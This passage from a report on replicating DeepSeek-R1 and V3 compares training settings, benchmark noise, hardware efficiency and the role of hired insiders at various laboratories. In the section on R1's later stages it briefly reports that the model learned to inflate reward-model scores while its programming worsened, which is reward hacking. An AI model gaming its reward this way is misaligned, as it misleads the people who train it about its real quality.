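Missing details delayed this team by weeks rather than years. It released DAPO eight weeks after R1, with the training code and 17,000 mathematics problems, so later groups did not have to search for the same five changes. However, the team was not a typical outside group, since ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies.

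### What DeepSeek disclosed later

In September 2025 *Nature* published a longer account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper and its supplement gave most of the missing settings, and DeepSeek added the same material to its original report in January 2026. Researchers can now compare DAPO with the run it was meant to match.

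| Setting | DAPO | DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers generated per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates per round | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Longest answer allowed | 20,480 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Penalty for drifting (β) | None | 0.001 |
| Upper clip limit | 0.28 | Not stated |
| Training problems | Mathematics | Mathematics, code and science |

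Yu and colleagues used the same batch sizes as DeepSeek, so batch size can't explain the gap. The limit on answer length is a more likely explanation. Nine points of DAPO's 20-point gain came from better handling of answers that were too long, and DeepSeek let its model write answers 60 percent longer before cutting them off.

The clip limit is another candidate. Guo and colleagues give ε as 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, 50 times the usual value. A token with a 1 percent probability could then rise to 11 percent in one update. The lower limit, 1 − 10, had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. Guo and colleagues write that ε "plays a crucial role in training", since a low value blocks useful updates and a high one can make training unstable. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large value. Yu and colleagues, working outside DeepSeek,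 had also found that a low limit blocks useful updates, but they raised it far less.

It is unclear how many of the 17 points came from this setting. DAPO gained only 2 points from raising the limit, but raised it to 0.28 rather than 10. DeepSeek doesn't state which value it used for the Qwen model, and neither team reports running plain GRPO on that model with ε at 10. DeepSeek's later account also describes nothing like dynamic sampling, the technique that helped DAPO most. The two teams may have reached similar scores by different methods.

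Guo and colleagues also disclosed changes that DeepSeek made during training. It replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty for drifting from that copy did not keep the model close to its starting point. After 8,200 steps of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

DeepSeek has published samples of its training data but apparently not the full set. In the expanded report, DeepSeek promises the data "to the public at xxx", with no address filled in. The published description of the data may also be incomplete. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 questions, but the reasoning problems DeepSeek lists add up to only 80,000 to 90,000, so R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one described.

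### Noisy tests, leaked questions and Qwen

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Researchers reduce the noise by having the model attempt every problem many times. Yu and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem, but random variation in the model's answers alone still produces a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The gains of 1 and 2 points in their table are therefore too small to trust.

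Different groups also get different scores from the same weights. Hugging Face tested all six of DeepSeek's distilled models on AIME 2024, and its scores differed from DeepSeek's by an average of 3.7 points. The largest model scored 63.0 in Hugging Face's test and 70.0 in DeepSeek's. Both groups used 64 attempts per problem, so something else in the procedure must have differed. Hugging Face had thought the number of attempts probably explained the differences, because DeepSeek had not stated it for each test and gave the AIME figure only later.

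This makes small leads hard to interpret. In Hugging Face's tests, its 7-billion-parameter copy beat the original by 52.7 to 51.3, but DeepSeek had reported 55.5 for the original. DAPO's 3-point lead over DeepSeek's run is smaller than the usual difference between two laboratories' scores for the same model, so it is safer to conclude that DAPO matched DeepSeek's result than that it exceeded it.

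Leaked test questions are a further problem. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Light-R1 found some of the MATH-500 problems in several public training sets, including OpenThoughts, Bespoke-Stratos and one from Open R1. Of the projects the survey compared, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly described removing test questions properly. Many of the datasets drew on the same older collection, NuminaMath, so a leak in one could spread to others. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts from its pretraining data because they shared a run of ten tokens with a test, but it acknowledges that this method can't catch paraphrased questions.

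Nearly all the larger copies also started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and their recipes may not work as well on others. In DeepSeek's own experiments, its method failed on an unnamed 7-billion-parameter model but succeeded on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics. Reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces it, so a base model that has seen plenty of worked mathematics has an advantage. DeepSeek offers a similar explanation for V3-Base.

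Distillation seems to depend less on Qwen. DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 for a Qwen model less than half its size. The Llama model scored higher on GPQA Diamond, with 65.2 to the Qwen model's 62.1.

### The full R1

As of May 2026, Hugging Face's page still listed only the first of its three steps as complete. Other companies have emulated R1 by training large reasoning models with related methods, but no one appears to have publicly reported taking V3-Base through R1's four stages and comparing the result with R1.

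The cost of the final runs is unlikely to be the main reason. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing the fine-tuning data brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is about a sixth of what Cottier estimated for the final run of OPT-175B. The total excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments and the pretraining of V3-Base, but anyone could download V3-Base for free.

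The training software is harder to replace. During reinforcement learning, a 671-billion-parameter model writes thousands of long answers, a separate program checks them, and the chips then switch from generating answers to training. DeepSeek's system moves models in and out of the chips' memory between these phases and runs the slow checks while other work continues. DeepSeek described this system but released only the code for running the finished model.

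The later stages also depend on private data and human judgement. The next table shows how the model changed during training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| After the first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 62.1 |
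| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was within 2 points of R1 in mathematics, so most of the extra work went into making the model pleasant to use. For the first fine-tuning, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's working in a conversational style, another model used their rewrites as examples to produce more, and people checked the results. The second fine-tuning reused some of V3's private data. In the last stage, DeepSeek used reward models trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 safety examples. It used these rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to get higher scores from the reward models while its programming got worse.

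An outside group could make its own version of each stage, but it would have to choose the examples, the style and the stopping points itself. It would also have little to gain, because R1's weights were free from the first day, and a group with enough chips and engineers to repeat the training could build a better model instead.

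## DeepSeek-V3: reproducing the training efficiency

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released in December 2024. V3 drew attention mostly for its low training cost. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), which would cost $5.6 million to rent. Other groups then tried to train the same design as cheaply. By March 2026 Nvidia had come within about 9 percent of DeepSeek's speed on similar chips. But such tests measure only training speed. No outside group seems to have trained a model with V3's exact design from random weights and shown that it performs as well as V3.

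### The claim

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
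|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total covers only the official run, not earlier research and trial runs. Applying the allowance that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues made for such work on other leading models would put DeepSeek's computing cost for V3 at roughly $7 million to $22 million. The post-training figure of 5,000 hours also looks low because it presumably leaves out the training of an internal R1 model, whose answers V3 used to learn some of its reasoning.

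In DeepSeek's own tests, the pretrained V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. It scored 87.1 to Llama's 84.4 on MMLU and 61.6 to 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A full replication would have to match these scores as well as the cost.

### The speed behind the claim

DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took about 180,000 GPU-hours, so each chip processed about 1,543 tokens a second. The 6ND rule, with only the active parameters counted, turns this into a speed:

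(6 × 37 billion × 1 trillion) ÷ (180,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second,

or 343 TFLOP/s for each chip.

This simple count is too low because it leaves out attention, the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory, and a small extra module that DeepSeek trained to predict the token after next. DeepSeek's engineers later published measurements of about 250 billion FLOP per token and 385 TFLOP/s in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The speed is 432 TFLOP/s if the count includes attention to later tokens, which the model never uses but some training programs count anyway. The same training speed can appear as 343, 385 or 432 TFLOP/s, so tokens per second is a safer basis for comparison.

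A speed of 385 TFLOP/s is 39 percent of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, close to what EleutherAI and Ai2 achieved. But DeepSeek did most of its multiplication in 8 bits, and its utilization was lower than theirs when measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high.

V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needs little arithmetic per token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times as much as V3. The engineering achievement was reaching ordinary hardware utilization with a sparse model, whose experts are spread across many machines and have to exchange data constantly.

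### How DeepSeek kept the chips busy

In 58 of V3's 61 layers, a small router scores 256 experts for each token and picks the top eight. One more expert processes every token. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts evenly across 64 chips in eight machines, so each of these layers has to send tokens to the chips that hold their experts and then collect the results. Without special measures, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

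DeepSeek first reduced the traffic between machines, because the network connecting them was about a quarter as fast as the links inside each one. It limited the router to experts on at most four machines per token. The program sent one copy of the token to each of those machines, then used the faster internal links to pass it to the chips that held the chosen experts.

It also had to stop the router from favouring a few experts, since the chips holding the others would then sit waiting. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias b and chose the eight experts with the highest values of

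score + b.

After every training step, the program lowered the bias b by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by 0.001 for underloaded ones. The bias affected which experts processed a token, but not how much weight their outputs got.

DeepSeek ran the remaining communication at the same time as computation, using a schedule called DualPipe. Like EleutherAI, DeepSeek used pipeline parallelism, with 16 stages. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one portion of text with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other waits for data from other chips. It also feeds text in from both ends of the pipeline, which shortens the idle time when the pipeline fills and empties.

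For p stages, the idle time in the usual schedule is

(p − 1) × (F + B),

where F is the time for a forward pass through one stage and B the time for a backward pass. With DualPipe it is

(p ÷ 2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W),

where FB is the time for an overlapping pair and W is the part of the backward pass that works out the changes to the weights. Suppose F and W each take 1 unit of time, B takes 2 and FB takes 3. With 16 stages, the idle time falls from 45 units to 14. In practice, DeepSeek's engineers measured about 2 seconds of idle time in a training step of 20 seconds.

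The last method was 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory doubles the speed of multiplication and halves the memory that many stored values need. The difficulty is that DeepSeek's 8-bit format can't hold a number above 448 or a positive one below about 0.002. Programs therefore divide the numbers by a scaling factor before storing them:

scale = largest absolute value in the group ÷ 448.

When a whole table shares one scale, a single huge value can cause small ones to be rounded to zero. For example, if the largest value is 448, the scale is 1, and 0.0005 becomes zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 activations (the values passing through the network) and for every block of 128 by 128 weights. If the largest value in a group is 0.01, the program stores 0.0005 as 22 and later recovers it as about 0.00049.

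Another problem was that the chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the master copy of the weights in 32 bits and the most sensitive operations, including attention and the router, in 16 or 32 bits. In trials with two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training.

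### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

The DeepSeek-V3 report gives far more detail than OpenAI gave for GPT-2. It lists the number and size of the experts, the spread of the initial weights, the batch sizes and the learning rate schedule. The learning rate rose to 2.2 × 10^-4 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there until the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, and fell to a tenth of its peak over the next 4.3 trillion. DeepSeek also released the weights.

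In February 2025 DeepSeek published some of the software as well.

| Release | Purpose |
|---|---|
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to their experts and collects the results |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies 8-bit tables with block scaling |
| DualPipe | Schedules the pipeline |
| Profiling data | Records how computation and communication overlap |
| 3FS | Stores and serves files for the cluster |

DeepSeek did not release HAI-LLM, the training framework that joins these parts together, which its engineers wrote from scratch. It also did not release the training text. The report describes that text as having more mathematics and code than V2's, more languages and less repetition, but doesn't list the sources or their shares.

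Some smaller details are missing too. *Memory*, an outside analysis, works out how V3's training could fit on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. A simple program would need more than 100 times the memory of one chip. Following DeepSeek's description brings the total down to about 62 gigabytes per chip, but the analysis has to guess the precision of several stored values and assume that DeepSeek packed an unusual 12-bit format into exactly 1.5 bytes. Some reproductions use 16 bits instead. Gaps like these make a reproduction take somewhat more memory and time, but they are much easier to fill than gaps in a description of training data.

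### Outside measurements

The next table compares training speeds for the full-size design. It lists the number format each group used for most of the multiplication in the model's experts.

| Group | Chips | Format | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit | 1,543 |
| Zhejiang Lab, November 2025 | 256 Hopper | 8-bit | 1,193 |
| Nvidia, March 2026 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 1,412 |
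| Nvidia, March 2026 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 3,298 |
| Nvidia, March 2026 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 4,020 |
| Nvidia, March 2026 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 4,730 |

Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H100 and H800. The GB200 and GB300 contain chips from the next generation, Blackwell.

The Zhejiang result shows that one piece of DeepSeek's method can achieve little on its own. In *FP8-Flow-MoE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) first put 8-bit multiplication into an otherwise 16-bit training program. The program ran between 4 percent slower and 3 percent faster, depending on how they divided the model among the chips. Converting numbers between formats took up most of the time saved. Wang and colleagues estimate that the method in V3's report needs up to 12 such conversions for each forward and backward pass through a layer of experts.

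Their own version needs only two, because it keeps the data in 8 bits most of the way. It was up to 21 percent faster than the simple 8-bit version. They deliberately ran all these tests without overlapping communication and computation, so their chips could process more than 1,193 tokens a second.

Wang and colleagues also warn that rounding the same numbers twice, with different scales, adds errors. They avoid this by allowing only scales that are powers of two. DeepSeek had already used such scales for the data entering the experts, but its report mentions this in passing, among dozens of other details. A reader could easily miss it or not see why it mattered.

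Nvidia's result on H100s is the closest comparison with DeepSeek's run. Its chips processed 8.5 percent fewer tokens a second than DeepSeek's. By the simple calculation, they ran at 313 TFLOP/s, compared with 343 for V3. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, 368 TFLOP/s, because Nvidia counts more operations per token.

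The two runs can't be ranked precisely because they differed in other ways. Nvidia used half as many chips, which makes coordination easier, and its chips had faster links. Nvidia also forced the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts. In real training, the router's scores determine where tokens go, so some experts get more work than others and the rest have to wait. All three differences favour Nvidia, so the true gap was probably larger than 8.5 percent.

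Nvidia took at most 15 months after V3's report to get this close. It may have done so earlier, since the March 2026 paper describes software that Nvidia had been improving for some time. Nvidia also knows its own chips better than any other outside group could.

### Newer chips and better software

Nvidia's GB200s processed 2.8 times as many tokens a second as its H100s, with 8-bit arithmetic on both. This gain came mostly from hardware. GB200s have more memory and faster arithmetic, and Nvidia links 72 of them in one fast network. All 64 chips that share a layer's experts fit within that network, so their traffic doesn't cross the slower network between groups. GB300s were another 18 percent faster.

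Nvidia's test of both formats on GB200s isolates the effect of 8-bit arithmetic, which raised the speed by 22 percent. DeepSeek's engineers had to do a lot of custom programming to use 8-bit arithmetic on the H800. Later groups that buy GB200s need less special software because the hardware handles block scaling itself, with a separate scale for every 32 numbers. DeepSeek asked chip makers for such support in V3's report, though Nvidia had already announced it by then.

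A test on Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell chip, isolates the effect of DeepEP. PyTorch's developers and the cloud company Nebius trained the full-size design on 256 of these chips with TorchTitan, an open training program. With 16-bit arithmetic and standard communication, they got 651 tokens a second, apparently per chip. Switching only the communication software to DeepEP raised this to 859, a gain of 32 percent. Using 8-bit arithmetic for the experts raised it by another 7 percent, to 918.

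Even the best of these results is well below what DeepSeek got from older chips, and less than a quarter of Nvidia's figure for the GB200. Part of the difference is hardware, because the test used ordinary machines with eight chips each. The developers also trained on passages twice as long and recalculated all intermediate results to save memory, which adds work. They could not yet use 8-bit arithmetic outside the experts because parts of their software were incompatible.

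### A fast program is not a finished model

A throughput test can end after a few steps, and the model may learn nothing useful in that time. With forced balancing, the model can't learn which expert suits which token. These tests therefore show that a group could afford V3's training, but not that the resulting model would be as good as V3.

At the measured speeds, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens would take Nvidia's 1,024 H100s about 2.9 million GPU-hours, or nearly four months. The 256 GB200s would take 1 million GPU-hours, or five and a half months. None of the groups reports doing the full run.

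Two groups tested whether 8-bit training harms learning, but on models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with and without 8-bit training and got nearly identical loss curves. PyTorch's developers did the same for 1,500 steps. These tests are useful checks on the arithmetic, but they can't rule out problems that appear only in a larger model or late in a run, as happened with Marin's 32-billion-parameter model.

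The 2026 MLPerf benchmark comes closer to real training because the model has to reach a target loss. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, added V3 to version 6.0 of its training tests. Entrants train the model on C4, a public collection of web pages, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.6. They must use batches of at least 15,360 passages, the size DeepSeek used for most of its run, so that nobody can win with an unrealistically small batch.

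Entrants in the MLCommons benchmark start from DeepSeek's published weights. The benchmark covers only a small slice of a full training run, and in early tests the router sent too many tokens to some experts for about half of that slice. MLCommons had also switched to a tokenizer based on Llama's, which made the routing more uneven. To fix this, it trained DeepSeek's weights for 50 steps with the new tokenizer and gave all entrants the resulting weights as a starting point. Tokens are now balanced across experts for more than 98 percent of the benchmark.

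MLPerf is thus a fair comparison of computer systems, but it can't show whether anyone could produce V3's weights. Its target loss also isn't demanding. Small GPT-2 models reach a loss of 3.28 in the NanoGPT speedrun, although with different text and a different tokenizer. MLCommons also misdescribes the model, giving it 160 routed experts per layer, while DeepSeek's report gives 256.

The benchmark has nevertheless made V3 a standard model to study. *DeepSeek-V3*, the introduction to the series that includes the memory analysis, recommends the design to engineers about to train their own model. It calls V3 an unusually clean example of a mixture of experts, with only a few features that now look dated.

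### Full models on similar designs

The best evidence that others could use V3's design comes from companies that trained large models for their own purposes. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, less than seven months after V3. K2 follows V3's general design but has about a trillion parameters, so it is an emulation rather than a replication.

The optimizer paper *Dion3* (2026) explains that Moonshot also replaced DeepSeek's AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately, with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Muon is harder to run on many chips because each chip may hold only part of a matrix. Moonshot kept this manageable by using many small experts and only one layer without experts, compared with V3's three. Like DeepSeek, it divided the model among its chips by layers and by experts.

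According to *Dion3*, Moonshot was also lucky that earlier versions of PyTorch and Nvidia's Megatron code stored the optimizer's numbers in a way that suited Muon. Newer versions no longer do, so a group that copied Moonshot's published design and settings today could get a slower program.

SK Telecom in South Korea has trained two models of roughly V3's size, though it doesn't present them as copies. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters. The company started training it on 1,024 H200 chips and had to add 512 more to stay on schedule. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its pretraining used about 8.2 trillion tokens and, by the 6ND rule, half as much computation as V3's. SK Telecom reports that K2 is competitive with leading open-weight models, which by then were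 much better than V3.

These companies therefore had the skill to train a sparse model at least as large as V3. Their results can't show whether they matched its efficiency, because they used different training text and model designs, and either difference could produce a better score from less computation.

### Whether the code or the report mattered more

Nvidia's figures allow a rough comparison between DeepEP, which DeepSeek released as code, and the overlapping of communication with computation, which DeepSeek described in its report. Yan and colleagues found that on H100s, communication between experts took nearly 50 percent of each step with standard software. DeepEP reduced this to 30 to 40 percent, and adding overlapping reduced it to less than 5 percent.

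If the computation itself takes 1 unit of time, using shares of 35 percent for DeepEP and 5 percent for the final version gives the following totals.

| Version | Calculation | Total time | Speed-up over the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software | 1 ÷ 0.50 | 2.00 | – |
| With DeepEP | 1 ÷ 0.65 | 1.54 | 1.30 times |
| With overlapping too | 1 ÷ 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.46 times |

The estimate for DeepEP is close to the 32 percent gain on B200s, even though the chips and training program were different. Overlapping added more. Nvidia wrote its own version, which pairs forward and backward passes as DualPipe does but fits the schedule that Megatron already used. Its engineers could have studied DeepSeek's DualPipe code, so this isn't a clean test of what the report alone conveys. The calculation also ignores side effects, such as DeepEP occupying part of each chip, which made multiplication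 about 20 percent less efficient in Nvidia's tests.

The methods also depend on one another. On H100s, overlapping needs extra memory, which Nvidia had only because 8-bit storage had freed some. A group that tried 8-bit multiplication alone, as Wang and colleagues first did, would have seen almost no benefit and might have given up on it. DeepSeek's private framework combined all the methods from the start. Nvidia had to work out a new combination for each type of chip by repeatedly measuring what slowed the program down and fixing it.

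The released code therefore accounts for a limited part of V3's efficiency. Others no longer had to write some very specialized programs, and DeepEP worked in two unrelated training systems. But the largest reduction, a tenfold cut in arithmetic compared with Llama 3.1 405B, came from the sparse design, which anyone could copy from the report.

The code and the report explain V3's training efficiency much better than its quality. A group with DeepSeek's chips, settings and programs would still have to choose its own 14.8 trillion training tokens, so it could match the training cost exactly and still produce a worse model.

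## What hired insiders contributed

A recruit from another laboratory could bring skill in choosing training text. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarizes earlier research on inventors and engineers, which found that companies gain technical know-how by hiring people from employers that already have it. On this view, where a company's AI staff used to work may matter as well as how many it has.

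Nobody has run a fair test of whether insiders help a group replicate a language model, and only a few real cases come close to one. Such a test would compare two groups that start on the same day with the same papers, chips and money, but only one group would include someone who had worked on the original model or a similar one at a leading laboratory. If groups with insiders regularly finished sooner, or got a better model from the same computation, that would be good evidence that insiders bring useful know-how with them.

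An insider's general skill in large-scale training, such as recognizing when a loss curve won't recover, helps with any model. Unpublished facts about one model, such as which books it was trained on, mainly help someone copying that model, and they lose their value once somebody publishes them or finds a better method.

### From OpenAI to DeepMind and Anthropic

Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, probably the month OpenAI finished training GPT-3. By his account, DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, so the work probably started before the GPT-3 paper appeared. The team wanted the models for alignment research, including schemes that rely on communication between people and models. DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, about 14 months after Irving arrived.

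This account gives the order of events but not what Irving contributed. He could have brought experience training models, knowledge of what OpenAI was doing, or only a research agenda that needed large models.

The rest of Google is the closest thing to a control for DeepMind. It had enough chips but finished PaLM well after DeepMind finished Gopher. Cottier attributed the gap to DeepMind's stronger interest in scaling. Irving may have been one reason for that interest, but if so, he contributed a belief about what was worth building rather than knowledge of how to build it.

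Anthropic's founders knew far more about GPT-3 than any outside group. They included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two on the scaling laws paper. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes Mann as a former OpenAI engineer. Within two years of the company's founding, an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters outperformed OPT-175B and BLOOM in Stanford's HELM tests.

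That result fits the claim that insiders matter, but insiders were not the only difference. Anthropic had also trained its model to follow instructions, which Meta had not done with OPT-175B. And the result came from people repeating their own work, so it is weak evidence of how much one experienced recruit would help a group of outsiders.

### Mistral's first model

Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023, is the best-documented case of insiders working fast. Of its three founders, Arthur Mensch co-wrote DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix co-wrote Meta's LLaMA paper. The company released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that this took about four months from the founding (*Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*), while Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) gives three.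 According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the company had planned to introduce its first models in 2024.

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) compared Mistral 7B with Meta's Llama 2, using their own test procedure for both. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 63.8 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 26.1 | 35.4 | 47.5 |
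| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.0 | 34.3 | 52.2 |

Mistral 7B scored 60.1 percent on MMLU. According to Mistral, the smallest model above 60 percent in 2022 was Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters.

The Mistral 7B paper has 18 authors. Four had also co-written the LLaMA paper, and two the Chinchilla paper. Another, Teven Le Scao, was first author of the BLOOM paper, so some of the team's experience came from an open project with public logs.

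OpenLLaMA is a rough comparison because it includes a model of the same size as Mistral's from the same year. Geng and Liu matched LLaMA-7B in about six weeks using the LLaMA paper and RedPajama's finished dataset. Mistral's team took longer because it had to collect its own data and write its own training code, but its model beat a Llama 2 model nearly twice as large. If the founders' experience helped, it improved the model rather than shortening the work.

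Computing power could also explain much of that lead. Mensch said the company started with no GPUs and trained the model on about 500. If these were A100s running at 40 percent utilization, by the 6ND rule they could have trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3.8 trillion tokens in a month, nearly four times as many as LLaMA-7B was trained on. Jiang and colleagues don't disclose how many tokens they used or where the text came from, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lead came from longer training and how much from better judgement.

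Mensch told Gil that the team was fast because it was very motivated, took few holidays and worked in squads of about five people. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, he credits people with enough experience to deliver quickly. Cottier's estimates also suggest that a few experienced engineers can be enough to copy GPT-3.

The former Meta researchers probably contributed mostly general skill, since Meta had already published LLaMA's settings. They may also have known how Meta filtered its web pages, which RedPajama's team had to guess. Mensch told Sifted that Mistral had put a lot of effort into data and training algorithms, but he would not reveal everything.

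*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta got past the loss of these researchers, the "Mistral exodus", and released Llama 2 in July 2023. Meta still had its code, its data and many of the researchers' colleagues. Departing researchers can therefore bring skill to a new company without the old one losing it, at least for a while.

### Meta's recruits in 2025

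By mid-2025 Meta was trying to hire people with experience building frontier models. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed, and it had no reasoning model. Fortune (2025) published a memo of 30 June in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed 11 new recruits and their earlier work. Jack Rae had led the Gopher and Chinchilla projects at DeepMind, Trapit Bansal had helped create OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, and Shengjia Zhao had helped create GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

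The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, nine months after the memo. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the team rebuilt its pretraining software, model design and data selection in that time. From tests on a series of small models, Meta estimated that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. In *Muse Spark* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 52 points on its index of general ability, against 18 for Maverick a year earlier. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher.

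Meta's case comes close to a before-and-after test of hiring insiders, because the company already had chips, money and the published papers when it trained Llama 4. The recruits are a plausible cause of the gain in efficiency, which looks too large to be ordinary progress. It far exceeds the yearly gains METR cites for small GPT-2 models, though larger models may have improved faster.

But Llama 4 was a weak starting point, so part of the gain was catching up. The jump in the index exaggerates the improvement in pretraining, since Muse Spark reasons before answering and Maverick did not. DeepSeek had published the main method behind R1 five months before the memo, so Meta could have learned to train a reasoning model without hiring anyone from OpenAI. Meta also planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, up from $28 billion in 2023. The company has not said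 which improvements came from the new staff.

Meta's later progress was also quick. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored a preview version of Muse Spark 1.3 at 62 points, behind only two Claude models. That suggests the team had a process it could repeat, but it doesn't show who built that process.

### Thinking Machines

Experienced founders don't always produce a leading model quickly. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab more than a year before it released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026). The table shows scores that Artificial Analysis published that month, after a revision of the index lowered Muse Spark's original score (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026; Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model*, 2026).

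| Model | Background of the team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Founded by former OpenAI staff | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta, with recruits from rival laboratories | 51 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, which grew out of work at Tsinghua University | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | Meta, with recruits from rival laboratories | 43 |
| Inkling | Founded by a former OpenAI executive | 41 |

Thinking Machines' Inkling was the best open-weight model from an American laboratory, but it scored 10 points below GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company focused on models that customers can adapt rather than on benchmark scores, so the score isn't a full measure of its skill. Thinking Machines had experienced founders, but Axios reports that it still used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from China's Moonshot AI, in the last phase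 of training.

### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

The students who copied GPT-2 and the volunteers at EleutherAI had no known insiders, although EleutherAI's members talked to researchers at the leading laboratories. DeepSeek is a harder case for the claim about insiders, because V3 and R1 were close to the best models of their time.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the 223 contributors to DeepSeek's five main papers through OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one, 31 of them for one year. The list of American institutions has one entry for Google and none for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The Google entry is a current affiliation, so that person may have joined Google after working on a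 DeepSeek paper.

The database probably confuses people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston place Zhenda Xie, who worked on all five papers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an optics society for eight years. College Towns, a website that looked up the team's education, lists two Chinese universities and an internship at Microsoft Research Asia for him. The American list also includes a children's hospital and several drug companies. Such mistakes would mostly add foreign ties the authors never had, so the true number is probably below 49. But OpenAlex relies on publications, so an engineer who worked at OpenAI without publishing could be missing.

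A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution adds two newer papers and covers 356 authors. Among those with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before.

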